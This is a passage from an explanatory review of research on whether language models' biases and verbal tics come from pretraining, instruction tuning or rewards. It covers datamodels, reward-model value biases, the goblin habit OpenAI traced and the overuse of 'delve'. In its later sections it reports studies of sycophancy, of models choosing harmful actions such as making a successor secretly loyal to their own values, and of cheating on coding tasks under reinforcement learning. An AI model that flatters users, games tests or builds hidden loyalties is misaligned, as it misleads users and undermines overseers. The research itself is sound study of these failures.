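Datamodels take the opposite approach and learn from a very large number of real retrainings. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 photographs. For every test image, they then fitted a formula to the classifiers' outputs:

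predicted output = constant + sum of the weights of the training examples included

The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so most examples get a weight at or near zero. On new random halves of the training data, the formula's predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the average output of retrained models. The formula also predicted the effects of targeted changes. For half of the test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make retrained models misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 chosen training photographs, or by mislabelling only 35. The training runs took only about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors, because each small classifier trained in seconds. Retraining a large language model hundreds of thousands of times would be infeasible.

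A search for counterfactual data sets uses a cheap ranking to decide which retrainings to try. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, looked for small changes to the training labels that would reverse a network's decision about one person, such as whether that person has a high income. They first treated the network as if it were a linear regression, whose prediction has the form

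prediction = sum over training examples of (influence of the example × its label)

where each influence depends only on the attributes of the people in the data. They averaged this ranking with another, based on how many of the network's units are switched on or off in the same way for the training example and for the person in question. They then flipped the highest-ranked labels, retrained the network and checked its decision.

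On three small data sets, an exhaustive search found 65 people whose decision would change if a single label were flipped, and Kim and colleagues found 61 of them using the ranking. On four larger data sets, they used it to flip up to 0.1 percent of the labels and reversed the decision for 9 to 22 percent of the people tested. Flipping random labels or those of the most similar people worked for 2.5 to 7.5 percent. They call influence functions less effective, but report only that these were too slow to use, taking between one and 70 hours per person on one of the small data sets. Each reversal was observed by retraining the model, not just predicted. But it concerns one person's decision, and many such reversals in both directions might leave the average bias unchanged. A reversal also doesn't show that the original labels were wrong.

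### What a ranking of examples leaves out

All of these methods rank training examples, or their labels, under one fixed objective, so even an accurate ranking cannot rule out the objective as a cause. In the example with five numbers, the influence function correctly identifies the 14 as the reason the output is 6 instead of 4. But if the loss is the absolute error, the best output is the middle value, which is 4 with or without the 14. The four combinations of data and loss therefore give 6, 4, 4 and 4, the same pattern as in the second crossed table. Either removing the 14 or changing the loss brings the output down to 4, but an investigator who looked only at influences would find only the first option.

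To include the objective, an investigator has to calculate the influences separately under each loss and compare them. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, developed a method that could do this. It compares two training procedures on the same data by fitting datamodels for each. For every test image, this gives two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, which the method scales to length 1. It then removes from the first list whatever it shares with the second:

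residual = w₁ − (overlap of w₁ and w₂) × w₂

The overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries. If there are two training examples and the two procedures' lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the overlap is 0.6 and the residual is (0, 0.8), so the second example matters only to the first procedure. The researchers look for groups of test images with similar residuals, guess what feature each group shares, and add that feature to other images to see whether it affects the two kinds of model differently.

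In one comparison, the residuals pointed to spiders photographed on their webs. Overlaying a web on other images raised confidence in "spider" by more than 10 percentage points in networks trained with random cropping and flipping, but by only about 1 point in networks trained without them. In a second comparison, networks trained from scratch relied on the colour yellow to identify land birds, while those pretrained on ImageNet relied slightly on human faces in the background. In a third, networks trained with a lower learning rate and larger batches were more likely to mistake a pattern of rectangles for a truck.

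Cropping changes the images a network sees in training, and pretraining adds another set of photographs, so only the third comparison leaves the data unchanged. Shah and colleagues could have compared two losses in the same way, but none of their three comparisons changed the loss.

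## Whether language models' biases come from pretraining or later training

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a large language model again with one thing changed, so most start from an already pretrained model and vary only the post-training. Some of their results suggest that post-training introduces biases, while others suggest that the biases come from pretraining.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

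Instruction tuning is the part of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and answers. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested whether instruction tuning gives language models some of the biases psychologists have found in people. One is the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure gain. A model had to choose between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000, and separately between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth more on average in both pairs, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 once it is certain.

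The researchers also tested belief bias, in which people judge an argument's logic by whether they believe its conclusion. They compared a model's verdicts on arguments about familiar things, such as diamonds, with its verdicts on arguments about invented words. For each bias they calculated

bias score = share of target answers with the biasing feature − share without it

where the target answer is the one that a biased person would give more often when the feature is present. A score of 0 means no bias, and a positive score means a bias in the human direction.

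| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias (valid arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DaVinci-002, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| DaVinci-003, also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| T5, pretrained only | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Mistral, pretrained only | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-Instruct, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 |

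The tuned models scored higher in every family, although two of the smaller differences were not statistically significant. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct are the best evidence that instruction tuning increases bias. OpenAI has not published exactly how its two DaVinci models differ from GPT-3, so something other than instruction tuning might explain their scores.

A pretrained model can also score near zero because it has not understood the question. In tests of a third bias, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. When the researchers first showed the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about as high as Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. In this case, tuning may only have exposed a tendency that Mistral already had. The other pretrained models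 still scored low with examples, and the researchers left the origin of the biases open.

### Swapping the instruction data

Three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), returned to the question with a crossed design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on the instruction data of both. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consist of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's data, Flan, cover more than 1,000 language tasks, and each example is a single question and answer. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. They trained each combination from three random seeds, which gave 12 models. To save computation, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

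They scored every model on 32 cognitive biases. Thirty came from an existing benchmark, which has 200 management scenarios for each bias and five variations of each scenario. In a test of anchoring, the model plays a manager who decides how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The control prompt simply asks for the percentage. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent, which should not matter. The score is

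score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) ÷ (larger of the two answers)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a human-like bias gives a positive score. For anchoring, k is −1, so a model that answers 50 percent without the anchor and 60 percent with it scores 0.17. The other two biases were the certainty effect and belief bias from the 2023 study.

Chance affected these scores considerably. For status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. When averaged over seeds, the scores partly matched those of the versions tuned by the original developers, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

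Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked which models lay close together. For this they used the silhouette, which compares a model's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group:

silhouette = (distance to other group − distance to own group) ÷ (larger of the two)

The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. The researchers calculated it from the 32 bias scores and again from the scores for separate scenarios. They also checked six models that other teams had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations.

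| How the models are grouped | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By an algorithm that looks for two groups | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by pretrained model does better than grouping by instruction data in every column. Using the scenario scores, and with no information about how the models were trained, the algorithm grouped the OLMo and T5 models by pretrained model with only two exceptions. The researchers concluded that these biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning makes minor adjustments.

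The ranking is convincing, but all the silhouette scores are low. The study also uses the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. This index implies that the choice of pretrained model accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the 32 scores and the choice of instruction data for about an eighth, while a random split would account for a little under a tenth. Most of the variation therefore comes from something else, such as the random seed or the effects of particular combinations of model and data.

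The averages for individual biases also show that no single answer fits all of them:

| Pretrained model and instruction data | Belief bias | Framing effect | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo with Flan | −0.23 | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5 with Flan | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and the framing effect (choosing differently when only the wording changes) depend on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the instruction data. Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) shows the opposite pattern. With 32 biases and only three seeds, a pattern like this could arise by chance for one or two of them. The researchers also chose belief bias because it already went in opposite directions in the two tuned models, so it is not typical.

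Before any tuning, the belief-bias scores were 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. Neither model showed the bias then, and it appeared in opposite directions after tuning. This removes most of the apparent contradiction with the 2023 study, which compared models before and after tuning. All 12 models in the swap had been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures how much the choice of instruction data matters but cannot measure the effect of tuning itself.

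The swap may understate the influence of the instruction data, because the tuning was light. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias and 0.86 on status-quo bias, while the researchers' own T5 models, tuned on a small part of the same data, averaged 0.10 and 0.19. Using more examples or training all the weights might have changed the pretrained models' biases more.

### What "pretraining" includes

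OLMo and T5 differ in objective, architecture and size as well as pretraining text. OLMo learned to predict the next token from the ones before it, while T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of a passage. T5 also has separate layers for processing input and generating output, and it is larger. "Pretraining" in the study's conclusion therefore covers all of these differences together. The swap shows that much of the bias was determined before instruction tuning, but it gives no reason to attribute that bias to the text rather than to T5's fill-in objective.

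The check with Llama 2 and Mistral is better controlled in this respect because both models learned to predict the next token and have similar architectures. This makes the pretraining text a more likely explanation for the difference between them, but neither company has published its text. The sample is also only six models, which can be divided into two groups of three in just ten ways, so even a perfect separation by pretrained model would occur by chance one time in ten.

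### Values that reward models inherit

Pretraining can also affect a finished model through the objective used in later training. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with whatever that language model has learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this remains in the reward model's scores.

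They asked a question with a one-word answer and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. Earlier work had applied this method to two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human comparisons. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built from Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

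To find out whether this difference was general, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. They used word lists from psychology that cover agency (such as "success" and "ability") and communion, meaning close relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so it is unlikely that the Llama-based models just give agency words high scores regardless of the question.

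The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. Both kinds of reward model therefore tended to rank words about love and friendship near the top, and the contrast between "freedom" and "love" makes them sound more different than they are.

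The researchers found the same contrast in the language models themselves. They asked small Llama and Gemma models the same questions and ranked the words by the probability each model gave them as answers. Llama favoured agency words and Gemma communion words in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so the difference was present before instruction tuning.

To compare two language models over their whole shared vocabulary, they used the score

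½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability of a token in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The difference between the logarithms is the reward that would turn one model into the other, by the formula that combines a base model with a reward. The factor in front removes tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 40 percent and Gemma 5 percent. The score is then 0.225 × log 8, or about 0.47. A nonsense token with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion has a larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.000003. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 with a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

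Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same human comparisons, loss and training settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More comparisons narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 largely removed it. The results depended little on which of two collections the comparisons came from.

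That number may not apply elsewhere. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another group still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training included a term that preserves the language model's ability to write text. The two starting models also differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" is a broad label here, as it was for OLMo and T5. The researchers inferred the effect on a finished chatbot from the reward models' highest-scoring words, but a preference in one-word answers might matter less in a long reply.

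Even so, the controlled runs show that identical comparisons and an identical loss can produce different objectives. Suppose a chatbot leans towards agency because its reward model does. An investigator who traced the bias to the reward might then find nothing wrong with the human comparisons, because the preference came from the reward model's pretraining text. If the chatbot and the reward model were built from the same language model, the preference would enter twice, through the chatbot's starting weights and through the reward. An investigator who varied the penalty for moving away from the base model would attribute the second part to the reward, although it also comes from pretraining.

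### Pretraining on altered descriptions of AI

Testing the effect of the pretraining text directly requires changing the text while keeping the architecture and objective the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* for models with 6.9 billion weights. They suspected that language models choose harmful actions partly because so much of their pretraining text, from science fiction to AI safety research, describes AI systems doing so.

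The researchers trained their baseline model on 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. For a filtered version, they used a list of words to find documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 percent of the total, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. For two other versions, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These included news articles, research papers and stories, and described an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI took the harmful action in one version and the acceptable action in the other.

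The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

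Every model then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices. The last two columns are for the questions with matching documents, after the researchers told the model either that it was an AI assistant or that it was a "helpful, honest, and harmless" one. The rows marked "at the end" are for models trained on the added documents only in the final 1 billion tokens before post-training.

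| Pretraining text | Before post-training, matching questions | Before post-training, new questions | After, "AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 41 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Harmful AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Harmful AI added at the end | 74 | 68 | 48 | 43 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
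| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1 | 1 | 14 | 9 |

The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of added document, which covered the same situations in the same forms and in nearly equal numbers, but differed in whether the AI acted harmfully. Before post-training, models given the documents showing harmful behavior throughout pretraining made harmful choices 51 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for models given the other kind throughout. On the new questions the rates were 40 and 6 percent, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Pretraining text can evidently cause a bias of this kind.

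Much of the benefit survived post-training. The model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI throughout was 36 percentage points below the baseline before post-training and 22 to 29 points below it afterwards, depending on the instructions it received. The advantage of filtering shrank proportionally more, from 14 points to between 4 and 10.

The model that read documents about harmful AI throughout pretraining made more harmful choices than the baseline before post-training, but fewer after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with clear examples of bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training. A model that read the documents only at the end still made more harmful choices than the baseline after post-training. The documents' effect on the finished model's bias therefore depended on when the model read them, which nobody could have predicted from the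 pretrained models' answers alone.

Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers could afford only one run of each. Their error bars show variation between question wordings, not between training runs. A gap of 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point gap between the baseline and the model with harmful AI throughout could be. The baseline is also hard to interpret. Because the researchers presented the options in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would make the harmful choice half the time. The baseline model had the strongest preference for one position, so its 45 percent may partly reflect choosing by position rather than content.

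This post-training may also have been less likely than most to remove the effects of pretraining, since its safety examples mostly dealt with dangerous or toxic requests, not with deception or power-seeking by the model. OLMo 3 7B, whose developers did not add these documents, made harmful choices only 14 percent of the time when told it was an AI assistant, about the same as the models trained on documents about well-behaved AI. It differs from those models in many other ways, but its score suggests that a model can reach a low rate without altered pretraining text.

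### Sycophancy and the reward

The best evidence that later training strengthens a bias concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For example, a model might confirm a wrong calculation because the user seems sure of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that sycophancy often increases during training on human preferences, and that earlier studies had mostly observed the increase without separating its causes. They worked out the conditions under which it should increase.

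Suppose a user states something false, and the base model agrees with a probability of p. Let A be the average of exp(reward ÷ β) over its agreeing answers and C the same average over its correcting answers, where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. At the end of training,

change in the rate of agreement = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) ÷ (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

If p is 20 percent and A is twice C, the rate rises by 13 points to 33 percent. If p is zero, the rate stays at zero whatever the reward, because there are no agreeing answers to reinforce. If A equals C, the rate doesn't change. Sycophancy therefore grows only if the base model sometimes agrees with false claims and the reward favours agreement. A crossed design reveals this kind of joint effect.

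When the penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends only on which answers earn more reward on average. A weaker penalty can reverse it, because the exponential gives the highest rewards much more influence. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, earns 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.3. With β at 10, agreement falls slightly, from 20 to 19 percent. With β at 0.5, it rises to 58 percent, though a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect it to fall.

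Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's bias towards agreement to the people who compare answers. If these people tend to prefer answers that support the user's view, a reward model that predicts their choices will give such answers higher rewards. In the researchers' experiments, these gaps in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up. As a remedy, they leave the comparisons unchanged and subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the base model's level.

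The formula explains only the change during training on reward. It starts from the base model's 20 percent, which may come from either pretraining text in which people often agree with each other or earlier instruction tuning.

### Which findings conflict

Several of these results are compatible because they concern different training stages or different behaviors. Post-training lowered the rate of harmful choices in Tice and colleagues' baseline model, whereas training on human preferences often raises sycophancy. Both can happen because raters may well reward agreement with a user's mistake and still reject deception. The framing effect could still come from pretraining even if later training raises sycophancy, since different biases can have different sources.

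The claim that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments conflicts with other evidence. Flan-T5's belief bias score was 0.50, compared with −0.03 for the pretrained T5, and post-training nearly halved the rate of harmful choices in the model that had read about harmful AI throughout pretraining. The swap supports the narrower claim that, when developers tune two models in a similar way, the choice of pretrained model affects the pattern of biases more than the choice of instruction data.

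Findings about reward models also conflict. Shapira and colleagues write that any systematic tilt in a learned reward is a "statistical footprint of the feedback distribution", meaning that it reflects the preferences in the human comparisons. But in Christian and colleagues' runs, reward models trained on identical feedback had different tilts. The amount and coverage of the data probably explain the disagreement. The theory describes a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences accurately, and with about 100,000 comparisons the Llama and Gemma models came close to agreeing. But probably few of those comparisons involved one-word answers about the greatest thing ever. Where a reward model has had little feedback from raters, its scores depend more on its earlier training.

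## Whether a language model's verbal habits come from rewards or from examples

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward, and then found them in the example answers it used to tune a later model. A verbal habit can therefore start with the objective and continue through the data. The same question arises in disputes over why models overuse words such as "delve" and why post-trained models give such similar answers to a repeated request.

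An investigator first has to establish that the model overuses a word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the context requires, and recommends comparing the model's text with human writing of the same kind. By this definition, the word "goblin" is not a tic in a fantasy story but probably is one in an explanation of a software error.

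### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. The check included the words "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them and asked for their inclusion. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The timing suggested that something about the new model was responsible, but the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

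GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI could see where it was concentrated. "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly across responses. That is a good argument against a trend, but there are other possible explanations. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which might have led it to mention goblins without any special training. People who chose this personality may also have asked about fantasy games more often than other users did.

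OpenAI next examined the rewards by using Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the data sets. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in what users asked, but it does not isolate the effect of the word itself. An answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI does not report replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring both versions, which would separate the two effects without any retraining.

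It also does not report how large the reward advantage was, but a small one would have been enough. When a penalty of strength β keeps a model close to its base, a reward advantage equal to β multiplies the odds of a habit by about 2.7. For a rare word, that is an increase of about 170 percent, close to the 175 percent seen after GPT-5.1.

Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, as if one had gone from 1 to 3 percent and the other from 0.02 to 0.06 percent. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. This is plausible, because the same weights produce the answers under every prompt. But both rates would also have risen in proportion if some other part of the training had encouraged creature words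 everywhere. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations.

### How far a trained habit spreads

The goblins inspired an outside experiment on this kind of spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tuned two small language models on answers that always included the word "Goblin". Every training example began with the same system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. The researchers repeated the training with 15 different system prompts and calculated

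narrowness = goblin rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

After a model was trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned goblins under many other prompts. With some of the more distinctive training prompts, it mentioned them mostly under the training prompt. To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before any tuning. They tested goblins and three other behaviours, using 120 tuned models in total. Prompts further from the default tended to produce habits that spread less to other prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

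These results make it plausible that goblins spread from Nerdy, but they also show that such spread is not automatic. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under a prompt for a playful persona, the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. This gap does not contradict OpenAI's finding, which concerns relative increases, because a habit can triple in two settings and still be far more common in one. The training also differed, in that the researchers' models learned from example answers that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward increased the frequency of a word the model already used occasionally.

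Their one experiment with rewards measured cheating on coding tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced cheating in 42 to 55 percent of cases. Adding a penalty for departing from a reference persona reduced this to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains. How far a rewarded habit spreads therefore depends partly on the rest of the objective.

### From one model's reward to the next model's examples

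Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. OpenAI describes how this can pass on a habit that began with a reward. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in the answers it generates during training. If developers then use those answers to tune another model, that model will mention goblins more readily too, even where nothing rewards it for doing so.

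A search of the example answers used to tune GPT-5.5 found many that contained "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

An invented example shows how the loop complicates attribution. Suppose that a model mentions goblins in 0.1 percent of its answers when nothing encourages them, that the reward triples the rate, and that each new model starts at its predecessor's final rate because it learns from its predecessor's answers. The first model ends at 0.3 percent, the second at 0.9 and the third at 2.7. Before training the third model, the developer could have removed the reward, filtered the goblins out of the examples, or done both. The third model would then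 have ended at these rates:

| | Reward kept | Reward removed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples kept | 2.7 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Examples filtered | 0.3 percent | 0.1 percent |

The reward started the habit, and without it the examples would never have mentioned goblins unusually often. By the third model, however, filtering the examples lowers the rate more than removing the reward does, so a developer who can make only one change before the next training run should filter the examples.

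### What OpenAI's evidence does not separate

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and also filtered training data containing creature words. Doing both is sensible if the aim is to end the habit, but if later models mention fewer goblins, nobody will be able to tell how much each change contributed. The company reports no retraining that changed only the reward or only the examples.

GPT-5.5's goblins could have come from its own reward, from its predecessors' answers, or from both. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, and the company does not say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. The instruction against goblins in Codex's prompt does not show where the habit came from either. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of the listed creatures and other animals unless they are clearly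 relevant to the request.

Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March. The published shares imply that total mentions would have fallen by about 66 percent without any change to the model if Nerdy users had moved to the ordinary setting. The fall therefore confirms that the mentions were concentrated in Nerdy responses, but it is not further evidence about the reward.

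The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI does not say how many data sets it audited or what share of the example answers contained creatures. "Many" examples could be an ordinary number in a large collection, since people do ask for stories about goblins. OpenAI also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures. If a reward model produced the scores, the preference could have come from that model's pretraining, as some reward models' preferences for particular words do.

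The evidence is strongest for the claim that the Nerdy reward favoured answers with goblins, because the audit compared answers to the same task. It is weaker for the habit's spread to other prompts, and weaker still for how much the reused examples added. Training four models, one for each combination of using or omitting the reward and the creature examples, would measure how much each contributed.

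### Who taught ChatGPT to "delve"

Researchers outside AI companies have had to study verbal habits without seeing the rewards. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts, mostly from biomedicine, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They set aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept the 21 that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. One of these, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

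Looking for a cause, Juzek and Ward found that the 21 words were much rarer in scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not copying the frequencies of its pretraining text. Some commentators had suggested that human raters brought the words in from their own varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, but Juzek and Ward found no variety in which the words were especially common. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training text or the example answers used to tune it.

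To look for an effect of post-training, Juzek and Ward used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to measure the unpredictability of human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. With the pretrained model, the two kinds of text scored almost the same, at 1.62 and 1.63. With the chat version, ChatGPT's text was clearly more predictable, scoring 0.89 against 1.05 for the human text. Something in post-training had apparently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style. But the chat version was trained on both example answers and human feedback, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

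If human feedback causes the overuse, raters should prefer text with the overused words. In a first experiment, 201 people in India showed no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the opening sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, designed a better test. They had the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue thousands of abstracts, and scored each word by how much more the tuned version used it. "Nuanced" scored highest, rising from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. They then had the tuned model write many abstracts from the same notes, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many high-scoring words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people to rate the pairs, mostly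 in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4 percent of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the overused words.

Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant. However, their main test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same average, but the reported significance test compares that average with zero instead of 50 percent. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 49 to 56 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected if people had no preference.

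Training can amplify even a preference this small. Developers usually assume that the log odds of preferring one answer equal the difference between the two answers' rewards, so a preference of 52.4 percent implies a reward difference of about 0.1. Training would then multiply the odds of the favoured version by 2.6 with β at 0.1, and by about 120 with β at 0.02. Llama 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but its ideal result follows the same formula.

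The results for single words fit this account less well. When the version with more overused words contained "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, participants chose it only 46.6 percent of the time. The raters who trained Llama may have felt differently, since they worked before the word became known as a sign of AI writing, but the experiment cannot show that.

Juzek and Ward attribute the difference between the two Llama versions mainly to human feedback, because nobody had shown that instruction tuning makes models overuse words. The goblin case weakens this argument, since its tic words appeared in the example answers. Some developers release a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Counting "delve" and "nuanced" in the output of each copy would show whether the increase comes before or after the human comparisons.

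### Why repeated answers become alike

Post-trained models often give less varied answers than the pretrained models they came from, an effect called mode collapse. In an extreme case, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to pick evenly among several options, more than 94 percent of calls gave the same option. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary more than the distribution they should match.

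Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the human comparisons. People tend to like familiar and predictable text, so raters should favour the more typical of two equally good answers. The researchers measure how typical an answer is by its probability in the base model, and write the reward as

reward = quality + α × log(base probability)

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for a model tuned by reward gives

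new probability ∝ base probability × exp(quality ÷ β) × exp(α × log(base probability) ÷ β)

The last factor is the base probability raised to the power α/β, so

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(quality ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1 and typical answers become more likely at the expense of the others. Suppose the base model tells one joke 60 percent of the time and an equally good one 40 percent of the time. If α and β are both 0.1, γ is 2 and the more typical joke rises to 69 percent. If α is 0.57 and β stays at 0.1, γ is 6.7 and it rises to 94 percent.

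Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters found the more typical answers more helpful, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But typical wording may also be easier to follow, in which case the raters' preference for it could reflect clarity rather than bias.

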